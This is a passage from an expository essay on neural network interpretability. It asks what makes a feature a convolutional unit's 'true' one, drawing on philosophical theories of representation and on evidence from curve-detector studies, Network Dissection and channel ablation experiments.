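Here *d* is the number of units in the layer, and *m* is the fewest units with an effective switch that the layer needs to solve the task. If *m* is 60, all the units in a layer of 60 must match, but only 15% of those in a layer of 400. Units are therefore more likely to match across networks when the task is hard or the networks are small, because networks with many spare units can solve the same task in different ways. The theorem also requires close linear agreement between the networks, and the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers often lack it.

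Which units appear in a deep layer also depends partly on which ones the early layers happened to develop during training. Brown and colleagues trained a network, froze its early layers, and trained new later layers on top of them from a different random start. Freezing only two blocks of layers made the units in the new later layers match the original ones much better.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features through the training of two language models, so their results apply to convolutional networks only by analogy. They fitted a sparse autoencoder at each of seven points in training and matched directions that responded to the same text. New features appeared about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than later. About 50 features in each model were especially persistent. In the larger model, switching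 them off raised prediction error nearly four times as much as switching off the same number of similar but less persistent features.

After the first 1% of training, these features kept responding to mostly the same things, but their directions kept changing. Some of that change may come from training a new autoencoder each time. If the same thing happens in convolutional networks, a feature could persist while the units that carry it change. Someone examining one unit at two points in training could then find that it detects different features, even though the network represented both throughout.

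### What recurrence would show

Culcu (2025) argues in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect different architectures to converge. By this reasoning, a feature that appears in every training run is probably natural to the task, the data and the kind of network. A researcher who explains such a feature in one network can therefore expect to find it in others.

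The recurrence of a unit across training runs is only weak evidence about what that unit detects. de Varda and colleagues treat whether a unit recurs and whether it matches an interpretable property as separate questions. Artefacts can recur, as lopsided kernels did in the networks that Alsallakh and colleagues studied. Mixtures may recur too, because networks may converge on similar arrangements of superposed features, as Longon and colleagues point out. A unit could therefore respond to both cats and cars in every training run.

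A unit can also have a definite role that no unit in another network has. Take two programs that find the largest number in a list. One goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far in a variable, while the other sorts the list and takes the last entry. The second program has no matching variable, but we can still establish what the first program's variable holds by reading how that program sets and uses it.

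Similarly, the fourth-layer channels that had no close match could each have a clear role in their own network. A researcher would have to examine that network to find the role, and could not assume that the explanation applies elsewhere. The channel may also compute a mixture of features. A unit that computes *a* + 0.8*c* has a definite role even if it appears in only one training run, but calling it an A detector would be wrong.

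## What would make a feature the unit's true one?

Researchers use the word "feature" both for parts of the network, such as a unit that computes *a* + 0.8*c*, and for patterns in the image, such as A and C. They have to decide which they mean before asking which feature is a unit's true one.

### Vehicle and content

Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, separates the two senses with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. A representation's vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and its content is what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be a unit's activation or the activation along a direction, and the content might be fur.

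Williams shows that even single papers use "feature" in both senses, for vehicles and for contents. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues write that features "are connected by weights", which can be true only of vehicles, but they also describe units that recognise features of dogs, which are contents. In their 2022 paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues mostly mean contents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also call curve detectors, which are vehicles, a feature.

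"True feature" changes meaning in the same way. Suppose a researcher shows that people understand a learned direction better than any single unit, and concludes that the direction is one of the network's true features. This is a claim about the vehicle. If the researcher then prints the direction's preferred pattern and calls that the true feature, the claim is now about content, and the evidence no longer supports it. Even if the direction is the right part of the network to study, it may respond to grass when it is labeled "cow".

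The preferred pattern is an input, not the vehicle or the content. At best it is an example of the content, as a photograph of a spaniel is an example of a dog, and like any example it has details that don't matter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes the question of what makes an internal state a representation from the question of what gives it one content rather than another. Most disputes about a unit's feature concern the second question, which has at least five proposed answers.

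### What drives the unit hardest

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues gave this answer explicitly in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). They recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects in front of the frog's eye. One of the four kinds of fibre they found, the "net convexity detectors", responded to small dark objects that entered the receptive field. The response to a moving object was largest when the object was about half as wide as the field. With a field 7 degrees wide, a dark square 8 degrees wide had no effect if it entered edge first but produced a good response if it entered corner first. Waving a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye produced no response. A fly-sized object moving across the photograph produced an excellent response, but the same object fixed to the photograph and moving with it produced none.

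Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They conclude that a fibre measures how much a stimulus has of the quality that excites the fibre most. This gives a definite procedure and requires no assumptions about what the animal is trying to do. Activation maximisation automates the first half, finding what excites the unit most.

Gull chicks provide the best-known counterexample. A herring gull chick pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, *Tinbergen revisited*, 2009), which makes the parent regurgitate food (Macmillan, *Releasing a Fixed Action Pattern*, textbook figure). But Tinbergen and Perdeck found in 1950 that chicks peck faster at a long, thin, red rod with three white stripes near the tip than at a parent's bill. Biologists call such a rod a supernormal stimulus. No gull has a bill like that, and the rod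 provides no food. If the best stimulus fixed the content, we would have to say that chicks detect striped rods and that a parent's bill is a poor match.

A simple rule can produce this result. Suppose the ratio of length to width is 1 for pebbles, 4 for bills and 12 for the rod. A chick that pecks at a rate proportional to this ratio will easily tell bills from pebbles, but it will also peck three times as fast at the rod as at a bill. Nothing in a normal nest is thinner than a bill, so nothing penalises a response that keeps rising with the ratio. Training can leave a classifier with the same kind of rule. A search that is allowed to go beyond the range of the training photographs will then find the equivalent of the rod.

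A thesis on a related species, *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus*, complicates the gull case. It found little support for Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation that the rod resembles the bill as a newly hatched chick sees it from the nest, and some evidence that chicks prefer food that is red, thin or striped. If the preference for the rod is an adaptation to food, the rod is a better guide to the purpose of pecking than it first appears, though the experiments could not rule out other interpretations.

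Defenders of this answer can point out that Lettvin and colleagues did more than look for the best stimulus. They described their method as finding what excites a fibre most, then finding the aspect of that stimulus for which "variations in everything else cause little change". The tests with the photograph belong to the second step. This procedure is much better than printing a preferred pattern, but it relies on the responses to many other stimuli, so the maximum alone does not determine the content.

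A neuron's best stimulus is also hard to find in practice. Kreiman (2019) points out in *What do neurons really want?* that a patch of 100 × 100 black or white pixels allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ different images, and that neuroscientists still do not know whether the stimuli they use for visual neurons are the best ones. If the best stimulus defined the feature, they would not know the feature of any neuron in the visual cortex.

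### The whole response function

A second answer is that a unit's feature is its complete response function, meaning its activation for every possible image. This avoids the problem that very different functions can share a maximum, and someone who knew the whole function could predict the unit's activation for any image.

But an exact specification of the unit's function hardly explains it. The weights of an artificial network already provide one, and people look for features because they cannot understand the weights. Lettvin and colleagues faced a similar choice. To measure the effect of curvature alone, they would have had to test every arrangement of three spots moving in many different ways, so they preferred to describe each fibre as simply as possible.

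This answer also makes errors impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that it is a cat. If her belief represented whatever causes it, its content would be "a cat or a small fox", and she would not be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Similarly, the spoon that activates GoogLeNet's dog-fur unit would not be a false alarm, because the unit would detect "fur or that spoon".

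A unit's true feature could be the best short summary of the function it computes, so that an error is any departure of the function from that summary. This fits how researchers test labels, by checking whether a label predicts new activations. But choosing the best summary requires a standard for how much accuracy to give up for brevity and which images count. The function doesn't determine this standard, so it has to come from either the researcher's purposes or the unit's role in the network.

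### What the activation carries information about

An activation carries information about something if knowing the activation reduces our uncertainty about that thing. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe this as the least restrictive concept of representation and say it is common in machine learning. Anyone with a set of images and the activations they produce can measure this information, and the measurement covers the whole range of activations, including the moderate ones that a preferred pattern leaves out.

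The problem is that almost everything carries information about something, so on this view a person's heart rate would represent their excitement, and green leaves would represent past sunlight. Baker and colleagues also consider a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its activity carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small element of a texture, so it would represent all three. Errors are also hard to explain this way. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side for an object, although their visual system has as much information about the object's location as anyone else's.

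Kreiman trained a small convolutional network on photographs of biological cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice. It classified 78% of new photographs correctly, where guessing would give 17%. Its output units were selective for these categories, but he argues that this does not show that the network understands what they mean. A system that understood the categories would connect lemons with pineapples, and would know that a tennis ball belongs with a racquet even though it looks more like a lemon. A unit that tracks a category may therefore represent only what its members look like.

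One way to choose between candidate features is to test the unit on cases where they occur separately. If all red apples are ripe, a response to redness also carries information about ripeness, but testing the unit on a variety that stays green when ripe will show which of the two matters. Photographs of cows on beaches would do the same for cows and grass. This narrows down the feature, but only among candidates that someone has thought of and that can occur separately.

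### What the activation is for

Many philosophers therefore add the idea of a function, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. Hearts have this function because pumping blood helped animals' ancestors survive. A damaged heart keeps its function even if it cannot pump blood, and a representation can likewise be wrong by failing to perform its function. Training a network is similar to natural selection, since it keeps changes to a unit's weights that reduce errors in the output.

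Proponents of these theories disagree about which part of the history fixes the content. They usually use a simplified example of a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are good to eat. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the visual signal. The frog's prey-catching system survived because it supplied food when the signal coincided with food, so she takes the content to be "frog food". Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. That system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for detecting nutritional value. She therefore takes the content to be "something small, dark and moving".

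A frog that snaps at a dark pellet makes a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's, because the theories differ about what the frog's signal represents. Jerry Fodor used the case to argue against all such theories. If all the flies in the frog's world are small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things are flies, then snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so natural selection cannot settle which the signal represents. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes this indeterminacy as a leading reason to think that attempts to explain content in natural terms may fail.

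Millikan and Neander can each answer Fodor, because each theory picks out one content. Their disagreement with each other is harder to resolve, and it carries over to networks. One example is the unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. Training kept the unit because it helped the later layers label cows correctly. Millikan's reasoning gives the unit the content "cow", so its response to an empty meadow is an error. Neander's reasoning gives it the content "grass", so the same response is correct. "Grass" is the better label for predicting the activation, while "cow" better explains why the network has such a unit.

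A visual system responds to an animal by responding to the light it reflects, so the content could be either the animal or the light. Neander adds a condition that helps decide between them. She argues that evolution favoured the response to the light as a means of responding to the animal, and not the reverse, so the animal is the content. Similarly, a unit could represent fur, and not merely fur-like pixels, if training favoured its response to the pixels because they usually came from fur.

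Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that comes into existence by accident. On theories that make function and content depend on history, Swampman's brain states would have neither, because he has no evolutionary past, although he would behave just as Davidson did. Likewise, a network that received its weights by chance would lack the features of a trained network with identical weights. This consequence is odd, and it is awkward for researchers who study the weights and often know little about the training.

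Some defenders reply that intuitions about impossible coincidences should not count against a theory of real systems. Others drop the history and define a state's function by what it contributes now. A unit's function would then depend on what later layers do with its activation. Researchers can investigate this by changing the activation and observing the output.

### A useful description

The last, deflationary answer is that there is no fact about what a unit represents beyond the usefulness of describing it in a certain way. Richmond develops a version of this view for neuroscience in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* He argues that philosophers should ask what talk of representation does for scientists before they try to define representation.

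His example is a computer found on a beach. To understand it, the finders would call its voltages 1s and 0s and its circuits logic gates, because they could then use a logical model to work out what causes what inside the machine. Researchers have treated the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculations, in the same way. When they argue over which relationship in the sky one of its parts represents, they are arguing over which model fits the part. "This unit detects fur" would likewise link a part of the network to a model, and the link is good if the model fits the network's causal structure. This explains how researchers manage without an agreed definition, and why "grass" and "cow" can both be good labels.

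In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist* (2015), Neander objects that this position is unstable. She suggests that, when pressed, it tends to collapse into one of its rivals: dualism, on which content is something over and above the physical world; eliminativism, on which there is no content; or naturalism, on which ordinary natural facts determine content. We can ask, for example, why "fur" is a more useful label for a unit than "Tuesday". If the reason is that the unit's causes and effects fit fur, those facts seem to determine its content, which is naturalism. If there is no reason, the unit has no content, which is eliminativism.

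Richmond can accept the first half of this. He calls his account realist because a model either matches the causal structure or doesn't. But he rejects the assumption that the explanation works by attributing an extra property, "representing fur", to the part. He and a naturalist therefore disagree less about which experiments to run than about what to call a good result.

The frog and the chick show how far apart the answers are.

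| What fixes the content | Frog's visual signal | Chick's pecking response |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest response | A dark object half as wide as the field, moving in jerks | A long, thin, red rod with white stripes |
| The whole response function | The response to every possible stimulus | The pecking rate for every possible object |
| Information | Small dark moving things, flies and food, all at once | Thin red things, bills, parents and food, all at once |
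| What the signal's producer responds to | Something small, dark and moving | Something thin and red |
| What the signal's user needs | Frog food | A parent that can provide food |
| Usefulness to the researcher | Whichever label fits the study | Whichever label fits the study |

Pecking at the rod is plainly a mistake only by the standard in the fifth row. By the standard in the first row, the rod is the right target and the parent is only an acceptable one.

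### Four kinds of evidence

Neuroscientists say that brain areas represent things even though philosophers have not agreed on what representation is. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence neuroscientists offer for these claims into four kinds. Let *s* be the feature in question, *r* the response and *n* any other feature. The entropy *H*(*s*) measures our uncertainty about *s* in bits, and the mutual information *I*(*s*; *r*) is how much of that uncertainty *r* removes.

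| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*) | How well we can infer the feature from the response |
| Specificity | *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*) | How much of the response's variation the feature explains |
| Invariance | 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* given *s*) / *H*(*r* given *s*) | How little other features change the response when *s* stays fixed |
| Functionality | Causal tests | Whether later processes use the information |

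The first two terms mean something different here than in medical testing, where they refer to the true positive and true negative rates.

To see how the measures work, suppose half the photographs in a set show a dog, and the main object is on the left in half of the dog photographs and half of the others. One unit fires for 90% of the dogs and 10% of the other objects, whichever side they are on. A second unit fires for every dog on the left and for nothing else.

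| Unit | Feature we test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance to side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires for most dogs on either side | Dog | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Fires only for dogs on the left | Dog | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Fires only for dogs on the left | Dog on the left | 1 | 1 | Nothing left to explain |

The second unit fires for a quarter of the photographs, so the entropy of its response is 0.81 bits. If we know that a photograph has no dog, we can be sure the unit is silent, but if we know that it has a dog, 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so knowing whether there is a dog removes 0.31 bits. Knowing the side as well removes the remaining 0.5 bits, which makes the invariance zero.

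Each of these measures averages over many images, so a single preferred pattern cannot provide any of them. It does suggest which *s* to test. If the unit responds less to some other image, the comparison also shows that the activation depends on something in the image, without showing what. Sets of varied patterns, such as those that Cadena and colleagues generated, give evidence about invariance, but only near the top of the activation range. Neither a single pattern nor a varied set gives evidence about functionality, because the search that produces them ignores the layers after the unit.

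A unit whose preference changes with position resembles a case that Pohl and colleagues describe in the brain. Parts of the parietal cortex respond to how many items a person sees, but in one brain-scanning study the preferred number depended on the size of the items, which suggests that the area represents a mixture of number and size. By the same reasoning, Conv2-113, whose preferred shape changes within 13 pixels, does not represent a shape alone. But Pohl and colleagues also describe how a group of cells can have an invariance that its members lack. Contrast affects single neurons in the primary visual cortex, yet researchers can read a pattern's orientation from the whole population regardless of contrast. A network could therefore represent a shape at every position even if none of its units did.

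Under this framework, information alone is also too weak a criterion. Processing can preserve information about the input but cannot add any, so the raw image contains at least as much information about dogs as any later layer. At later stages, responses tend to become more specific to complex features and more invariant to simple ones. Evidence that a feature is used has to come from interventions. In a 1990 experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that preferred a certain direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. The preferred stimulus was a good guide to the neurons' role in this case, but stimulation was needed to show this.

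Pohl and colleagues do not offer the four dimensions as a definition of representation. Someone who thinks content depends on information will care most about sensitivity, while someone who thinks it depends on use will require functionality for any claim.

### Must a network have features at all?

Asking for a unit's true feature presupposes that the network's computation divides into features. The strong feature hypothesis is that everything the network computes with is a feature, and that each feature has its own direction and a meaning people could state. Many examples support the weaker claim that networks represent some things as directions. They give little support to the strong hypothesis, because researchers notice and publish the directions they can recognise.

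One argument against the strong version is a regress. If a network recognises dogs by activating its dog feature, we still have to explain how the dog feature recognises dogs. We can appeal to simpler features such as ears and fur, but the explanation must eventually reach processing that is not itself recognition. A network might also compare each image with a thousand faint templates, each slightly more common in photographs of dogs, and add up the results. The total would be a good dog signal, though no single template would stand for an ear, fur or anything else with a name. Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that the network as a whole behaves as if it had a rule that no part of it contains.

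Other parts of a network may have a clear role without representing anything in the image. For example, a computer program often keeps a counter of how many times it has repeated a step. The counter is essential, but no one could learn its purpose by looking at the program's inputs. If a network has a unit like this, the unit's preferred pattern would be meaningless however well the search worked.

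In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that there is one correct way to divide up a network. Sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries find more and finer directions, which is called feature splitting. For example, a network might store three colours and three shapes in six directions. A dictionary with room for nine could learn one direction for each coloured shape, such as "red circle", and describe the same activations just as well. Many researchers treat splitting as a fault in the method that hides the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the true level, and that researchers should likewise judge a division of a network by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention. The best division may therefore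 differ between tasks such as detecting deception and controlling outputs.

Even under this pluralism, some ways of dividing up a network are worse than others by any of these standards. Random directions, for example, did worse than units in de Varda and colleagues' tests on language models. Someone who believes in true features can also argue that current dictionaries are poor instruments. But the strong hypothesis predicts that larger dictionaries will eventually settle on one set of directions, so continued splitting counts against it.

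### What position and repeated runs imply

If the feature is whatever drives the unit hardest, position dependence and disagreement between runs are both serious problems. A border unit that prefers a different pattern from the central unit has a different feature, so the channel as a whole has none. Only the run that reaches the highest activation matters. The dark-to-bright edge would not be part of the two-edge unit's feature, even though it drives the unit 90% as hard as the other edge. A search cannot prove that there is no higher peak, so a better search could always replace the supposed feature with an unrelated pattern.

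Neither finding is a problem for the view that the feature is the whole response function. A different response at another position is one more fact about the channel, and each run samples the same function at a different point. But on this view, no picture or set of pictures could be the feature.

If a unit's content is the information its response carries, disagreement between runs of the search is irrelevant, because the measurement does not use the search. It depends on the range of images the network receives, so an artificial picture that never occurs among them contributes nothing. Position does matter, because a response that depends on both an object and its place, like that of the unit that fires only for dogs on the left, carries less information about the object.

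On one view, a unit's true feature depends on how the rest of the network uses its output. Later layers receive only a number from the unit, so if two runs produce different pictures with the same activation, this unit cannot pass the difference on, although other units may. The pattern's position in the image is part of the feature if later layers rely on it. Otherwise, a weak response near the border can be a malfunction, like a damaged heart's failure to pump properly. The traffic-light detector's blind spot would be an example.

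For a deflationist, both questions are about which description to choose. A researcher who labels a channel to find out why a detector misses traffic lights should include the position, while one who compares textures can leave it out. If two runs suggest different labels, the better label predicts more of what the researcher needs to know, and calling it "true" adds nothing.

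## What evidence would identify a unit's feature?

The theories of content differ on what "this unit detects curves" means, but under all of them a picture is not enough evidence. The most thorough attempt to gather more is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a study of ten channels in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Cammarata and colleagues argue that each channel responds to curved lines and edges in one orientation. These channels are a convenient test case because a computer can draw curves by formula and the layer is close enough to the image for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

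Cammarata and colleagues split "detects curves" into four claims:

- curves themselves cause the activation, and not something that tends to accompany them;
- the units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures;
- the units have no second, unrelated function;
- the ten units together cover all orientations.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues list seven arguments for these claims.

### Pictures and photographs

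The first argument comes from feature visualisation. Every search produced curves, even with a diversity term, so these units, unlike the cat-and-car unit, are unlikely to respond about equally to two different things. The searches did not test for weaker responses. The pictures also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which Cammarata and colleagues call combing. They suggest that curved objects such as wheels and clock faces often have such lines, or that combing is a side effect of how the network builds the detector, but they cannot tell which explanation is right. So even in this well-studied case, nobody knows whether combing is part of the feature.

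The second argument uses photographs from the whole activation range of unit 379. The unit fires for 11% of image patches, and its average activation before the ReLU is about −200. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the picture. Weak ones came from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves turned by more than 45 degrees. The activation therefore falls in an orderly way as images depart from the preferred curve, which the preferred pattern alone cannot establish.

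Many of the images that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight, which gives its exact contribution to the unit. They then used activation maximisation to generate pictures of the contributing features, and the pictures showed curves. However, these pictures share the weaknesses of activation maximisation.

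Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The groups separated well by activation, but some images that activated the unit were in the "unrelated" group. The researchers found faint curves in many of these and suggested that the unit detects curves better than people do. They may be right, but re-examining only the images that contradict a hypothesis can only increase agreement with it. A second person should therefore re-label a sample of disputed and undisputed images without knowing which are which.

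Most images labelled as curves activated the unit barely or not at all, partly because strong activations are rare. Suppose 8,900 of 10,000 patches leave the unit silent and 10 activate it strongly. If the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of the silent patches, that makes 89 false curves, compared with 10 real ones among the strong activations. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation level by its contribution to the unit's average output. An activation of 500 in 0.1% of patches contributes as much as an activation of 5 in 10% of them. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, but a weak second function would produce the same result.

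### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

The third argument uses drawn curves, which directly rule out clocks as the feature because a drawing contains nothing but the curve. Some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. Straight edges in a narrow band of orientations also produced a partial response, so the researchers tested whether having the right orientation was enough to activate the units strongly, whatever the shape. They drew angles and gradually rounded the corners, and the activation rose as the shapes came closer to curves.

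The drawings also showed that tiny changes in orientation or curvature can shift the activation by several standard deviations. So "responds to curves in this orientation" describes the general trend well but doesn't reliably predict the response to any one image. Drawings also test only the shapes someone thinks to draw. In a similar test, Conv2-113 appeared to be a corner detector until Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes.

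The fourth argument is joint tuning. The researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit. That unit's activation fell along a bell-shaped curve while the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. A clock detector would have kept firing, since a rotated clock is still a clock. But rotation cannot reveal a mistake that applies to all ten units. If they all need combing as well as a curve, activation will still pass from one unit to the next. The ten units also leave some orientations uncovered, including two large gaps. Other units that respond to curves in two different orientations help to fill these gaps.

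### Reading and rewriting the weights

The remaining arguments are based on the weights. The layer below mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 × 5 block of weights connects each of them to each full detector. When the two have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the full detector adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. This fits the observation that the simpler detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while the full detectors do not respond to them.

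The weights are the best evidence against a second function, because researchers can check them for another group of strong inputs. Olah and colleagues found none, but they could not explain many of the smaller weights. Together, 200 inputs with weights of 0.05 can contribute twice as much as one input with a weight of 5. Interpreting the weights also depends on labelling the simpler detectors correctly, which requires the same kinds of evidence one layer down.

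Because a unit's positive weights lie along a curve, the curve must pass through a particular part of the unit's receptive field to activate it. The description "detects this curve wherever it appears" therefore fits the channel better than the unit.

The sixth argument is about how later units use the curve detectors. Units in the next layer that take strong input from them respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as we would expect. But a connection doesn't show how much the network's answer depends on it, and we also have to identify the later units' features correctly. One of these units, 4a:406, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves with odd responses at two other angles, but in photographs it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

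The last argument comes from replacing trained units with hand-written ones. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their account of how curve detectors work. The hand-written units responded much as the trained ones did to drawn curves of various radii and orientations. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes the work as a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. A vague label such as "likes round things" could not produce working weights. But if a trained unit also responded to something else, the replacement would lack that response, and a comparison on drawn curves would not reveal the difference.

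Olah and colleagues conclude that curves activate these units, and that any other cause must be rare or weaker. They expected studying the curve family to take a week, but it took months. In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 channels quite well.

### Ten detectors or one continuous feature?

Later work supports the label "curve" but questions whether it should be applied to the ten channels. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. Some of the learned directions matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. One of the units that respond to two orientations split mainly into three directions, one for each curve and one for both. When Gorton increased the pressure to use few directions, the direction for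 both curves weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the combined direction was an artefact. These examples come from an early report, not a systematic survey.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) describes a second method, which learns directions from a layer's activations for an image and for its rotated and mirrored copies. A line direction matched itself after half a turn, but a curve direction did so only after a full turn. These results fit the labels "line" and "curve", since a line looks the same upside down and a curve does not, and they don't rely on anyone's drawings.

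Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, go further. They grouped directions into blocks and found that the curve detectors all take their readings from one continuous family of activation patterns. A simplified version shows what this means. Suppose that the layer stores a curve's orientation θ as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A unit with preferred orientation θᵢ can then compute

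ReLU(cos θ cos θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ − 0.8) = ReLU(cos(θ − θᵢ) − 0.8),

which is active within about 37 degrees of θᵢ. Ten such units, 36 degrees apart, cover the whole circle, but so would ten others with slightly different preferred orientations. Each unit's preferred pattern would correctly show one orientation, but the feature that the layer stores would be orientation itself.

Methods designed to find blocks will tend to find them, so Fel and colleagues first tested theirs on artificial data with known structure. The methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each hidden pattern, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This shows that the methods work when the data has block structure, but not whether InceptionV1 has that structure.

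### Matching channels to labelled concepts

Months of work on ten channels is not practical for a whole network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated a simpler test, using images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. For each channel, the method finds the activation that only 0.5% of positions exceed, enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, and marks the region above that level. The score is the intersection over union:

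IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|.

Here *M* is the region where the channel is highly active, *L* is the region labeled with the concept, and both counts cover all the images. A channel qualifies as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04.

That cut-off is low. Two regions of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off for this reason, and notes that only a small fraction of channels pass it even in the most interpretable network. The scores are low partly because of how they are calculated. If a channel is highly active in 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel shows the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The score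 is therefore better for comparing networks than for identifying one channel's feature.

The method can also only give a channel the right label if that label is on its list. It labelled one AlexNet channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Raters looked at the 15 patches that most activated each channel and judged whether its label fitted. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because the list had too few words for simple patterns.

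The method was better than judgement by eye for deciding whether units are more meaningful than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues had concluded that they are not. But when Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%, although the rotated activations contained the same information.

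Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to a VGG-16 network trained to classify 365 types of scene. Channel 150 matched aeroplanes with a score of only 0.09, yet a threshold on its activation distinguished ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the average of the accuracy on aeroplanes and the accuracy on everything else).

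If the channel is equally accurate on aeroplanes and other images, it exceeds the threshold for 85.6% of aeroplanes and 14.4% of other images. Only 0.2% of the images show aeroplanes, so about one in 85 images above the threshold would show one. An activation above the threshold is good evidence of an aeroplane when aeroplanes are common, but, as with the butterfly unit, the label "aeroplane detector" describes few of the images that activate the channel.

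### Switching channels off

To find out whether the network relies on a channel, a researcher can set the channel's output to zero at every position and measure how much performance drops. Bau and colleagues did this for the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier, without retraining it. They ranked the channels by how much removing each one hurt recognition of ski resorts, then removed groups of them and tested the network on new images.

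| Channels set to zero | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming the scene out of 365 (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four channels, which Network Dissection had labelled as detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the first score to 64.0%. Removing the snow channel alone lowered the score by 9 to 10 points, according to Feucht and Bau's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation* (2024). Across scene types, removing the 20 most important channels for each type lowered its score to an average of 53.0%.

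If setting channels to zero lowers a network's accuracy, that is strong evidence that the channels matter, which pictures and overlap scores don't provide. It is weaker evidence that the channels' labels are right. If the "snow" channel actually responds to any bright, smooth surface, removing it will hurt recognition of ski resorts just as much. A small drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because other channels may carry the same information. And zero may be an unusual value for a channel that is normally active, so some of the drop may come from giving later layers input they have never received.

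After a unit is removed, the kinds of images the network gets wrong are better evidence about the unit's label than the total drop in accuracy. Removing a channel that detects snow should reduce accuracy on glaciers and ski slopes but not beaches, while removing one that detects bright surfaces should reduce accuracy on beaches too. Olah reports a result of this kind from InceptionV1, where removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right.

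Researchers can also switch channels on. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door channels at chosen positions in the image. Doors appeared where a door made sense, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. Because the effect depended on position, generalising from an intervention at one position is no safer than generalising from a picture of a unit's preferred pattern.

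### Scoring a label

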